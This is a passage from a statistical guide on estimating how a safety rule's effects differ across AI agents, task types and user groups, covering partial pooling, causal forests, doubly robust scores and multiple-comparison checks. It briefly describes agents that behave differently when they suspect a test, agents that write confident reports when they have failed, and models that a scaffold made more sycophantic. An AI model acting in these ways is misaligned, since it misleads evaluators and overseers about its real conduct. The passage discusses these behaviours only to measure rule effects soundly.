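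Fitting both a pooled and an unpooled model is worthwhile. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five tasks, fitted one model with an independent effect for each task and another that pooled across tasks. The researchers chose the pooled model because it did better in cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts data that were not used to fit it.

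### When pooling goes wrong

Pooling can hide a real outlier. If an agent's measured effect is −40 points with a standard error of 6, the same formula gives about −14. The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, which makes a loss of 40 points practically impossible. A simple check is to divide the measured effect's distance from the mean by √(τ² + SE²). This gives 1.4 for the group at −12, which is unremarkable, and 5.3 for the agent at −40, which almost certainly does not belong to the same population as the others. The developer should report that agent's unpooled estimate and look for the cause. A distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve also helps, because it shrinks moderate differences but leaves extreme ones nearly unchanged.

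Less extreme cases are harder to spot. If the group at −12 really loses 12 points, its pooled estimate will average only −5.1. Groups with few runs shrink the most, and these are often the rare kinds of work that a developer is worried about. Adding runs for those groups reduces the shrinkage. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a way to free up runs by no longer repeating an item once the model behaves consistently on it and using the remaining runs on items with variable results.

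A hierarchical model can also produce estimates that the data do not support. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted one to 29,923 agent runs from nine benchmarks. It had terms for the AI model, scaffold, task and their combinations, but none for a rule change. They warn that the hierarchical model cannot separate effects between parts of the data that share no agents or tasks. If agent A did only chemistry and agent B only accounting, we could not tell from the results whether a loss in chemistry came from the agent or the type of task. The hierarchical model would still divide the loss between them, based on its assumptions. To separate the two effects using data, at least some agents have to do several types of task.

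Their results are another reason to treat each combination of model and scaffold as its own agent. On a scale where 1 means perfectly reliable, rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the model scores by at most about 0.10. Adding tasks averages out only the differences between tasks, so averaging out scaffold differences requires more scaffolds, and the same is true when estimating rule effects.

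### Turning a prediction model into an effect estimator

A hierarchical model needs categories, and these can be too broad. "Chemistry", for example, may cover both textbook questions and synthesis. Prediction methods such as gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, can use hundreds of detailed features instead. But these methods are designed to predict outcomes, and a developer wants to estimate how much the rule change alters them.

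In a paired experiment this is easy, because each task has a result under both rules. The developer subtracts each task's old-rule result from its new-rule result and can train any kind of prediction model on the differences. In an A/B test, each session has a result under only one rule, so the developer needs a way to estimate its result under the other.

The most direct way is to fit a separate model for each rule. One model, μ̂₀, is trained to predict success on the old-rule sessions, and the other, μ̂₁, on the new-rule sessions. The estimated effect for a task with features x is μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x). Statisticians call this the T-learner.

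Xiao and colleagues used this design to decide when an agent should make the extra query, which had caused some runs to succeed and others to fail. Using 93 tasks, they trained one model to predict success with the query and another to predict success without it. A third model estimated whether the agent had received a faulty observation. On 75 new tasks, each under four conditions, selective querying raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, or nine more successes in 300 runs. The agent never queried when the observation was correct.

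Separate models can mislead because their errors do not cancel. Suppose only 5% of sessions get the new rule. The old-rule model has enough data to estimate that synthesis tasks succeed 60% of the time, but the new-rule model has data on few such tasks and predicts its overall average of 78%. The rule then appears to raise the success rate on synthesis tasks by 18 points, though it may have had no effect.

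The X-learner copes better with arms of unequal size. It has four steps:

1. Fit μ̂₀ and μ̂₁ as before.
2. Estimate an effect for every session by filling in its missing result. For a new-rule session this is Y − μ̂₀(X), and for an old-rule session it is μ̂₁(X) − Y.
3. Train one model on the estimated effects from the new-rule sessions and another on those from the old-rule sessions.
4. Average the two models' predictions, giving the old-rule model a weight of e(x) and the new-rule model a weight of 1 − e(x), where e(x) is the probability that a session with features x got the new rule.

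With 5% of sessions under the new rule, 95% of the weight goes to the model that relies on μ̂₀, the better-trained of the two prediction models.

The R-learner removes the predictable part of the data first. Wang, Ayer and Yang (2025), in *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery*, trace the idea to a method for partially linear models. Let m(x) be the expected success rate over both rules combined, and let W be 1 for new-rule sessions and 0 for the others. The R-learner looks for the effect function that minimises:

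Σᵢ [(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) × effect(Xᵢ)]² + a penalty for complexity

In the first invented example, the rule cut success on chemistry tasks from 80% to 40%. With half of the sessions in each arm, m is 60% and e is 0.5. On average, new-rule sessions fall 20 points below m and old-rule sessions are 20 points above it. W − e is +0.5 for new-rule sessions and −0.5 for old-rule sessions, so the effect that fits both is −0.2/0.5, or −40 points. Subtracting m has already accounted for the difficulty of the tasks.

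### Doubly robust scores

The doubly robust score starts from the separate models and corrects them with the actual results:

φᵢ = μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ) + [(Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / (e(Xᵢ)(1 − e(Xᵢ)))] × (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ))

The last μ̂ is the prediction for the rule the session actually had. Suppose the models predict 80% success under the old rule and 70% under the new one, but the true rates are 80% and 50%. If half the sessions get each rule, a new-rule session scores −0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = +0.5 if it succeeds and −0.1 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.5 if it fails, which averages −0.5. Old-rule sessions average −0.1. The average over all sessions is −0.3, which is the true effect, even though the models predicted −0.1.

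A score of −1.5 can't be the effect on one session, so only averages of the scores are meaningful. The method is doubly robust, meaning that the average is right in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the assignment probabilities are right. In an A/B test the developer sets the probabilities, so the average is right in large samples even if the outcome predictions are wrong.

Once a developer has calculated the scores, estimating effects for groups takes little extra computation. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that calculates the scores once, to estimate the overall effect, and then averages them within each country or level of user activity. A developer can also train a prediction model on the scores to estimate the effect for each kind of task.

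All the methods for unpaired data require two conditions. First, no unrecorded factor can influence both which rule a session got and how the session turned out. Random assignment guarantees this, but logs do not. Second, every kind of session must have had a real chance of getting either rule. If a session had a 1% chance of getting the new rule and got it, its prediction error is multiplied by 100, so a few such sessions can dominate the result. If a rule reached everyone at once, there are no old-rule sessions from the same period, so none of these methods can replace the comparisons in the previous section.

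The prediction models should also not be trained on the sessions they score, because a flexible model partly memorises its training data. The usual solution is cross-fitting, in which the developer divides the data into, say, five parts and scores each part with models trained on the other four.

### Causal forests

A causal forest is a method for finding the features that predict how large an effect is. It consists of decision trees, which repeatedly split the data with yes-or-no questions. The algorithm selects the questions that best separate large effects from small ones, rather than successes from failures as in an ordinary decision tree.

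Suppose a rule lowers success by 2 points on average. Large models drop from 90% to 88% and small ones from 50% to 48%. One agent in ten has an email tool, and those agents drop from 70% to 50%, while the rest stay at 70%. An ordinary tree would split on model size, because success rates differ by about 40 points between large and small models, whereas a causal tree would split on the email tool, because the rule's effect differs by 20 points between agents with and without it.

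One tree is unstable, so the software grows hundreds or thousands, each on a random part of the data. To estimate the effect for a new task x, it counts how often each past session ends up in the same final group, or leaf, as x. These counts become weights αᵢ(x), which favour sessions that respond to the rule the way x should. The estimate is the R-learner's calculation with those weights:

Effect(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − e)(Yᵢ − m) / Σᵢ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − e)²

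A tree should use one part of its data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. Suppose a tree compares 20 possible groups, each with a standard error of 5 points, and the rule affects none of them. The group with the worst estimate will appear to lose about 9 points by chance. If the tree selects that group and its effect is estimated from the same data, the result will be that 9-point loss, whereas the expected result on separate data is zero. Statisticians call the exaggerated loss the winner's curse and the use of separate data honest estimation.

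Honest estimation, which uses separate data to find the groups and to estimate their effects, makes the estimates less precise, and there is some disagreement over whether it is always necessary. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (Alam, Kundu and Linero, 2025) uses simulations to compare it with using all the data for both steps. Honest intervals contained the true group effect at least 95% of the time, as intended, but were much wider. When ordinary regression used the same data for both steps, its intervals contained the true effect far less than 95% of the time. Models that strongly shrank differences between groups, as partial pooling does, generally performed well even when they used all the data for both steps. The amount of shrinkage has to suit the data, and estimating it from the data worked far better than fixing it in advance. Honest estimation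 seems the safer default for a decision about a safety rule because it does not depend on getting the shrinkage right.

### Features that describe agents and tasks

The most useful features are probably the ones from the forecast. For agents, these are the model family and version, the scaffold, the available tools and the baseline success rate. For tasks, they are exposure and the text of the request. Every feature must be fixed before the rule applies, so the list of tools an agent may use is valid, but the number of tool calls it made is not.

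The baseline rate has to come from runs that aren't used in the comparison. If the same old-rule runs are used for both, the new rule will appear to hurt tasks that succeeded by luck under the old one. Keeping only successful runs causes the same bias.

Text must be converted into numbers. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* is the closest published example, though it studied instructions for doing tasks well, not safety rules. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-14B once on every query-prompt combination.

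| Benchmark | Queries | Prompts | Runs | Rank agreement, causal estimator | Rank agreement, ordinary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 185 | 201 | 37,185 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| Charts | 102 | 201 | 20,502 | 0.128 | 0.098 |
| Data analysis | 164 | 160 | 26,240 | 0.151 | 0.135 |

The researchers used a language model to turn each query and prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers. They compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the few combinations of numbers that vary most. For the chart tasks, they kept 20 numbers for the query and 10 for the prompt. They then used gradient boosting to predict the part of the score that depended on the query alone, and a causal forest to estimate how the prompt's effect varied across queries.

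The last two columns show Kendall's tau-b, which measures how well predicted rankings match actual rankings on held-out data, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The causal estimator scored higher on all three benchmarks, but even 0.151 means putting only about 58% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. The scores are low partly because each combination had a single noisy run. On mathematics, the causal estimator did worse than ordinary prediction with 22,000 or 26,000 runs and better with about 29,000.

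Weak predictions were still useful for choosing among many prompts. Compared with a simple human-written prompt, selecting a prompt for each query raised accuracy from 88.3% to 90.0% in mathematics, from 50.3% to 54.8% on charts and from 54.0% to 65.3% in data analysis. On the chart tasks, accuracy fell when the researchers kept many more or many fewer numbers from the embeddings. But a developer deciding whether one rule harms one group needs a much better estimate than someone picking a prompt from a large pool.

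The study paired every query with every prompt, so no prompt could look worse because it got harder queries. The study is therefore good evidence that embeddings carry some information about effects, but it does not show that the method can correct biased logs. It also used only one small model, so it cannot show how effects differ between agents.

### Reasonable methods disagree

Different methods can give very different estimates from the same data. Alam and colleagues fitted six models to a survey of 13,059 people to estimate how the effect of smoking on self-rated health varied. The estimated amount of variation differed widely between models and was lower in the Bayesian ones, which shrink differences more.

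Two comparisons on medical trials are more worrying. *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (2023) applied 22 methods to two randomised trials and found that the choice of method strongly influenced which patients would get the treatment. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 methods on two stroke trials with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. None reliably predicted effects in data it had not trained on, even data from the same trial.

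Differences in effects may be harder to find in these trials than in experiments on agents. The treatments may have affected most patients similarly, while safety rules can have very uneven effects. Developers can also repeat a run in the other arm, but no patient could go through both. Still, 20,000 patients is more data than many agent experiments will have. A developer should use at least two methods and act only on differences that all of them find and that also appear in held-out data.

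### Why averaging predicted effects can mislead

*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who averages predicted effects over a country's sessions can get the wrong effect for that country, even when the training data come from a randomised experiment. A model that minimises its total error fits the largest groups best and pulls its estimates for small, unusual groups toward the overall mean. Its errors may cancel over the whole population but not within a country. Adding the country as a feature or using more data does not necessarily solve the problem.

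They checked this on an A/B test at Booking.com with 18.5 million sessions in each arm. The treatment was a free benefit for completing a hotel booking. They calculated each country's error as the average predicted effect minus the measured effect. The five largest countries supplied over 75% of the data, and their errors were all within one standard deviation of the countries' measured effects. Among the smallest countries, the errors ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations. Some of that spread must be noise in the measured effects, although the company had excluded countries with fewer than 10,000 sessions.

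The correction is another form of partial pooling. If b is the group's bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate, subtracting a share b²/(b² + σ²) of the estimated bias minimises the mean squared error. Suppose the model predicts an average effect of −3 points for a group, the experiment shows −12, and σ is 4. The estimated bias is 9, so the share is roughly 81/97 = 0.84, and the corrected effect is −3 − 0.84 × 9, or about −10.5. At Booking.com, subtracting the whole estimated bias increased the worst negative error by nearly one standard deviation, because it also subtracted noise. The partial corrections avoided this.

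Ratios add a second problem, because the average of the tasks' ratios can differ from the ratio for the whole group. Suppose half of a group's tasks fall from 80% success to 40%, a ratio of 0.5, and the other half stay at 20%, a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 0.75, but the group's success rate falls from 50% to 30%, a ratio of 0.6. Weighting each task's ratio by that task's baseline success rate gives the group's ratio.

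For groups the developer has already named, it is simpler to estimate each group's effect directly than to average predictions. The estimate can be either the raw difference between the arms within the group or the group's average doubly robust score.

### Finding groups that people can describe

A forest can estimate a separate effect for every task, but a developer who wants to narrow a rule needs a description of a group, such as "agents with an email tool and no human reviewer". A single causal tree provides such a description, but often a different one each time it is fit. In a simulation in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (Huang, Tang and Kenney, 2026), the number of groups a causal tree found kept growing with the sample size, even though the true groups stayed the same.

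An alternative, the causal distillation tree, has two stages. First, a flexible method such as a causal forest predicts an effect for every unit. Then an ordinary decision tree learns to reproduce those predictions from the features, and its leaves become the groups. The first stage removes much of the noise that makes a tree unstable. Data held back from both stages provide the estimate of the effect in each group.

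Huang and colleagues choose the first-stage method by repeating the process on resampled data and measuring how consistently pairs of units end up in the same group. In their simulations, the most consistent method was usually the best at finding the groups. But a strongly biased method can also be consistent, because it can make the same mistake every time.

They applied this to an HIV trial with 1,056 patients, which compared a combination of two drugs with one drug alone. On average, the combination raised the share of patients who avoided a serious decline by 13 points. The tree split patients by their count of CD8 immune cells, their weight and their previous treatment. Patients with many CD8 cells and little previous treatment gained 22 to 23 points, while lighter patients with few CD8 cells did not appear to benefit. The splits make medical sense, but finding the groups used half the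 patients, which left only 528 for estimating the effects.

If the developer only wants to find the worst-affected group, a simpler method may work. Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics* (2025) that effects within the most affected group must all be equal, because otherwise part of it would be affected even more. They prove that an ordinary model of the outcomes can find this group if the data divide into distinct blocks and outcomes within each block are constant under each rule. Their plain decision tree identified the group more accurately than specialised methods on a large set of mostly simulated data. Real tasks may not divide into such blocks.

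Alam and colleagues show that a Bayesian search that tries to make the groups' effects as different as possible favours groups whose effects are uncertain, all else being equal. Such groups are less likely to hold up in a later test. Alam and colleagues therefore add an adjustable penalty for uncertainty, which they suggest raising when the result will lead to a high-stakes decision.

### Choosing a method

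The thresholds in this table are rough starting points, not results from a study. They are meant for success rates near 80% and effects of at least several percentage points.

| Agents | Tasks and runs | Method to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | A few task types with at least 300 tasks each, run under both rules | Table of effects by group |
| 10 or more | Dozens or hundreds of cells, many with fewer than 100 tasks | Hierarchical model with an interaction |
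| Any number | At least 2,000 varied tasks, run under both rules | Prediction model trained on the differences |
| Any number | A/B test with at least 10,000 sessions and named segments | Average doubly robust score in each segment |
| Any number | A/B test with a large old arm and a small new arm | X-learner |
| Any number | A/B test with at least 50,000 sessions and no named segments | Causal forest, then a distilled tree |

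As with the average effect, repeated runs are no substitute for more tasks. Fifty tasks run 1,000 times each would still give a causal forest only 50 examples of what makes a task sensitive to the rule. Similarly, it is very hard to tell from three or four agents how much agents differ in general, so τ would come mostly from the developer's assumptions. In that case it is better to report each agent separately and pool only across task types.

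## Checking that differences between groups are real

Any of these methods can find differences between groups that do not exist. Suppose a developer tests a rule on six models in six domains, as in the GAP benchmark, and runs a separate test in each of the 36 cells at the usual 5% level. If the rule has no effect anywhere and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%, and the average number of false alarms is 1.8. People can usually think of a reason why a particular model would have trouble in a particular domain, so a false alarm can easily seem convincing.

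### Star signs in a heart trial

The best-known warning about differences between groups comes from ISIS-2, a trial that tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. According to the original report, *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988), 9.4% of patients assigned aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those assigned placebo. Aspirin cut the odds of vascular death by 23%, with a standard error of 4 points.

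The investigators then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard error 13) among Geminis and Libras, but it lowered them by 28% (standard error 5) among everyone else. CTSU, an Oxford clinical trials unit, reports 150 deaths among Geminis and Libras given aspirin and 147 among those given the placebo.

The ISIS-2 investigators included an analysis by star sign, in which aspirin seemed not to help Geminis, to show what chance can do even in a very large trial. They wrote that the best estimate for any star sign is the overall result. They were just as suspicious of the results for diabetics and for people with a previous heart attack. Aspirin seemed not to help either group, but these differences were about as large as the one between star signs. Another trial had hinted at the opposite for diabetics. Among patients with a previous heart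 attack, aspirin clearly reduced new ones, from 66 in 1,483 patients to 38 in 1,454, so it was hard to believe that it did nothing for them.

A developer can use a second outcome in the same way. If a rule really makes one model fail more programming tasks, that model's logs should also contain more refusals, blocked calls or abandoned steps.

The investigators expected real differences between patients to be mostly in the size of the benefit, not its direction. This assumption is riskier for agents, because the same scaffold made Opus more sycophantic and Llama less sycophantic. A developer should therefore not simply replace every group's result with the average.

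### Testing the difference itself

A common mistake is to find a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in another, and conclude that the groups differ. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, warn against this. The right test compares the two estimates directly. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give the formula for two independent estimates E₁ and E₂:

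z = (E₁ − E₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Their example is hormone replacement therapy, which cut the risk of fractures by 33% in trials where the women's average age was under 60 (P = 0.03) and by 12% in trials where it was higher (P = 0.22). The z for the difference, calculated on the log scale, is −1.24 (P = 0.2), so there is no good evidence that the effect differs by age, even though only the result for younger women is significant. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives a more extreme case, in which two identical experiments have p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 but their results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

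The formula doesn't work if two agents did the same tasks, because their estimates are not independent. The developer should instead subtract one agent's effect from the other's within each task, and use the mean and standard error of those differences. The developer should also not compare a group with a total that includes it.

With many groups, one test can check whether their effects differ at all. Let yᵢ be the effect in group i and ȳ the average of the effects, weighted by 1/SEᵢ²:

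Q = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / SEᵢ²

If all 36 cells have the same true effect, Q averages 35 and exceeds 49.8 only 5% of the time. The test is good at detecting many moderate differences but often misses a single badly harmed group. If one cell's true effect is four standard errors from the rest, Q exceeds 49.8 only about half the time, because the noise in the other 35 cells obscures the difference. Testing each cell separately detects it about 80% of the time, even with the strict correction described below.

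None of these checks would have shown that the star-sign difference in ISIS-2 was spurious. The two effects differ by about three standard errors on the log scale, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.003. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and correcting for this by multiplying 0.003 by 66 gives about 0.2.

### Registering groups and directions

Naming the groups before seeing the results, as in an A/B test, reduces the number of comparisons. With five named groups instead of 36 cells, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 84% to 23%. The developer should also register the expected direction of the difference for each group, as *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* recommends for medical research. False alarms are equally likely in either direction, so counting only differences in the expected direction removes half of them.

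Choosing the groups is only one of many decisions in an analysis. Gringras listed 29 decisions that could have been made differently, and reran the main comparison under 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers. A broader exploratory check covered 384 combinations. A developer who finds a harmed group under one combination should check whether the harm still appears under the others.

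Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) argue in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* that looking only at registered groups would throw away a lot of valuable information. They found that 40% of 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals reported at least one subgroup analysis. A sensible compromise is to list registered groups separately from any others that turn up. Results for registered groups can support a conclusion straight away, while the others are leads to test on new data.

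### Correcting for the number of groups

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten groups, a result must have a p-value of 0.005 or less, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those the developer accepts. The usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th a limit of 0.05 × i/m. The developer finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts the findings for that group and every group before it in the list.

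In this invented case, a developer compares the rule's effect in each of ten task types with its effect in the rest.

| Task type | p-value | Bonferroni limit | False discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Malware analysis | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Clinical notes | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Network set-up | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Email | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
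| Five others | 0.12 or more | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without a correction, the developer would accept five differences. The Bonferroni correction leaves two, and the false discovery procedure leaves four. That procedure's 5% guarantee applies to the whole list, not to each difference on it, so the difference for network set-up, which only just qualifies, is more likely to be a false positive than the one for chemical synthesis.

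The Bonferroni correction suits a public claim about one particular model, where a single error would be embarrassing and unfair. For a list of groups that engineers will investigate, it is better to control the false discovery rate. That guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated, while Bonferroni's holds however the tests are correlated.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

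A group can pass these tests and still have an exaggerated estimate because of the winner's curse. Even when the losses are real, chance has probably made the largest measured loss look worse than it is.

The cleanest remedy is to measure the worst group again on new tasks. Without new data, a developer can use cross-fitting, which means picking the worst group using half of the tasks, estimating its loss on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. The developer can instead use the bootstrap, resampling the tasks many times, picking the worst group each time, and measuring how much larger that group's loss is in the resample than in the original data. If the average gap is 5 points and the worst group originally lost 18, the corrected loss is 13.

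Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared such corrections in simulations of choosing the best treatment in an A/B test. Picking the worst group is the same problem with the signs reversed. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the chosen option's true value when the options were similar, and the uncorrected estimate was best when they were far apart. Corrections also make estimates noisier, sometimes so much that the experiment can no longer support a decision. In the invented chemistry example at the start, the 40-point loss is about thirty standard errors from zero and no other group has a loss nearly as large, so a correction would add noise without any benefit.

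Estimates for groups that an algorithm finds by searching are harder to correct. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes a correction that removes most of the exaggeration, but what remains can be about as large as the standard error. Estimates from partial pooling usually need no second correction if the pooling model is roughly right.

### Testing a ranking on held-out data

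A causal forest or a written forecast ranks every task by how much the rule should harm it. Chernozhukov and colleagues show how to test such a ranking without assuming that the model behind it is any good:

1. Split the data at random into two halves, and train the model on one half.
2. Use the model to predict the effect for every unit in the other half, and sort these units into five equal groups.
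3. Measure the actual effect in each group.
4. Test whether the five effects are equal, and whether the first group's effect differs from the last group's.

They call the results sorted group average treatment effects, or GATES. In a paired experiment, each one is the mean difference between the two rules within a fifth. In an A/B test, they come from a regression on the held-out half:

Y = α′X₁ + Σₖ γₖ (W − e(X)) 1(Gₖ) + error

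As before, W marks the new-rule sessions and e(X) is the probability of getting the new rule. 1(Gₖ) is 1 for sessions in group k and 0 for the rest. X₁ contains a constant and predictors of the outcome, which reduce noise. With each session weighted by 1/[e(X)(1 − e(X))], γₖ is the average effect in group k.

One lucky split could make a useless ranking look good, and an analyst might be tempted to keep trying splits until one does. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many random splits and report the median estimate. They also double the median p-value. For the confidence interval, they take the median lower endpoint and the median upper endpoint of the 95% intervals from all the splits. The resulting interval has a guaranteed confidence level of only 90%, because splitting adds uncertainty.

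Here is an invented result from 10,000 held-out sessions, half under each rule. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Fifth, by predicted loss | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Average loss in this fifth and those above | TOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 14 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 (lowest) | −9 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

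Each measured loss has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The first and last fifths differ by 10 points, which is about four times the standard error of the difference, so the model's predictions reflect a real difference between groups. The second and third fifths are in the wrong order, but they differ by only 1 point, which is well within the noise. A straight line through the five points has a slope of 0.43, so the real differences are less than half as large as the predicted ones.

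Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest rearranging the measured effects into the expected order to make them more precise. That makes no sense for a developer who wants to know whether the order holds, because rearranging assumes that it does. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) gives an estimator that does not assume any order.

Five groups are a coarse summary if the rule harms only 2% of tasks. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, use the whole ranking. Their starting point is the targeting operator characteristic (TOC), which compares the top share u of the ranking with everyone:

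TOC(u) = average loss in the top share u − average loss overall

The last column of the table shows it for u = 20%, 40% and so on. A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of the TOC over all values of u. The two main versions are:

AUTOC = ∫₀¹ TOC(u) du

Qini = ∫₀¹ u × TOC(u) du

With only the five steps in the table, AUTOC is (7 + 3 + 2 + 0.75 + 0)/5 = 2.55 and Qini is (1.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0)/5 = 0.88. A ranking unrelated to the losses would score zero on both, apart from noise.

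AUTOC weights the top of the ranking far more heavily than Qini does. It gives a unit 1% of the way down the list a weight of 3.6 and a unit 10% of the way down a weight of 1.3, while Qini gives them 0.49 and 0.40. In simulations with 400 units, Yadlowsky and colleagues found that AUTOC did better when the treatment affected a tenth of the units or fewer, and Qini did better when it affected more than about half. A developer worried about concentrated harm should therefore choose AUTOC before seeing the scores.

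To test a score, the developer repeatedly draws a random half of the held-out units, recalculates the score each time, and divides the original score by the standard deviation of the recalculated scores. Yadlowsky and colleagues applied such tests to two blood-pressure trials and found no significant evidence that the treatment effect varied with the rankings. In a large marketing trial, they found robust evidence of such variation for some advertising campaigns. A score near zero can mean either that the effects are all alike or that the ranking is bad.

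The ranking can come from any source, including the forecast of exposure, chance of a change, and cost. If the developer wrote the forecast before the experiment, they don't need any of the data for training and can use all of it for the test.

The held-out half must contain new tasks, not repeat runs of the training tasks. To test whether the ranking works for new customers or agents, the developer has to hold out all data from some customers or agents. A ranking can also pass and still be wrong about a particular country or profession, because each fifth mixes many kinds of users. Persson and colleagues point out that such groups are technical devices defined by the predictions.

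### Measurement errors that look like real differences

Held-out data give no protection against a faulty measurement, such as the keyword-based scoring that would have reversed some of Gringras's findings, because the same fault appears in both halves. Suppose a language model judges whether each run succeeded. If it passes a share a of the true successes and fails a share b of the true failures, and these shares are the same under both rules:

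Measured effect = (a + b − 1) × true effect

Suppose a rule lowers two agents' success rates by 20 percentage points each. The judge correctly labels 95% of the first agent's successes and 95% of its failures, so the measured loss is 18 points. The second agent writes confident reports even when it fails, so the judge catches only 70% of its failures, though it still correctly labels 95% of its successes. The measured loss for this agent is 13 points. The 5-point difference between the agents comes entirely from the judge's errors, and a larger experiment would make it more statistically significant without correcting it.

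Judge errors are a worse problem if the rule changes the judge's accuracy. Suppose one agent starts adding safety caveats under the new rule, and the judge therefore mistakes a tenth of its successful runs for failures. If the agent actually succeeds 80% of the time under both rules, its success rate will appear to fall by 8 percentage points.

To check for this, people can label a random sample of runs from each agent under each rule, without knowing the judge's verdict. A hundred labelled successes are enough to estimate an error rate of 10% with a standard error of 3 points. The developer can then correct each success rate before comparing them:

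True rate = (measured rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The format of an answer can affect its score as much as the choice of judge. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions typically changed scores by 5 to 20 points. The open-ended version raised the sycophancy score by 19.6 points and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9.2. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps may be weak evidence about the models themselves. If a rule leads only one agent to answer in prose, that agent's score could shift for the same reason.

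Parsing failures are easier to handle. The developer counts the unreadable outputs for each agent under each rule, then calculates the effects twice, once treating them all as successes and once as failures. If 5% of one agent's outputs become unreadable under the new rule, the two calculations will differ by 5 points for that agent, so a 4-point difference from the other agents could be due to how the unreadable outputs were counted.

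The hardest problem is that agents may suspect they are being tested. Suppose a rule prevents violations in 30% of runs when an agent believes the task is real, but changes nothing when it suspects a test, because it already avoids violations then. An agent that suspects a test in 80% of runs will show a gain of 6 points, and one that suspects it in 10% will show a gain of 27, even though the rule would help both equally in real use. It is better to repeat the comparison in a more realistic environment and see whether the difference between the agents shrinks. Comparing only the runs in which the agent voiced no suspicion would be unfair, because the rule itself may affect whether the agent voices suspicion.

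### How medicine rates subgroup claims

Medical researchers have a checklist for judging how credible a subgroup claim is. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes how a group of 15 experts reduced 36 criteria from 150 publications to five questions for randomised trials. The table applies these questions to the star signs and to a safety rule.

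| Question | Star signs in ISIS-2 | For a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | No | Compare the result with the written forecast |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | No | Look at tests of similar rules on the same model |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Yes, p is about 0.003 | Test the difference between the groups |
| Did they test few groups, or allow for the number? | No, 66 possible pairs | Count every group examined, including dull ones |
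| For a continuous feature, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Does not apply | Keep task length as a number instead of "short" and "long" |

The answers lead to a credibility rating of very low (roughly under a 25% probability that the difference exists), low (25–50%), moderate (51–75%) or high (over 75%). The p-value counts no more than any other answer. The instrument uses p-value thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The difference between star signs meets even the strictest threshold but fails every other criterion that applies.

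Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that the experts disagreed about them. They also don't know how often claims that score highly on their checklist turn out to be true, because researchers very rarely try to replicate a subgroup finding. The checklist is probably too harsh on very large effects that nobody predicted. Opus and Llama differed by about nine standard errors on sycophancy, which rules out chance however many comparisons Gringras made, so any doubts about that result should be about the measurement.

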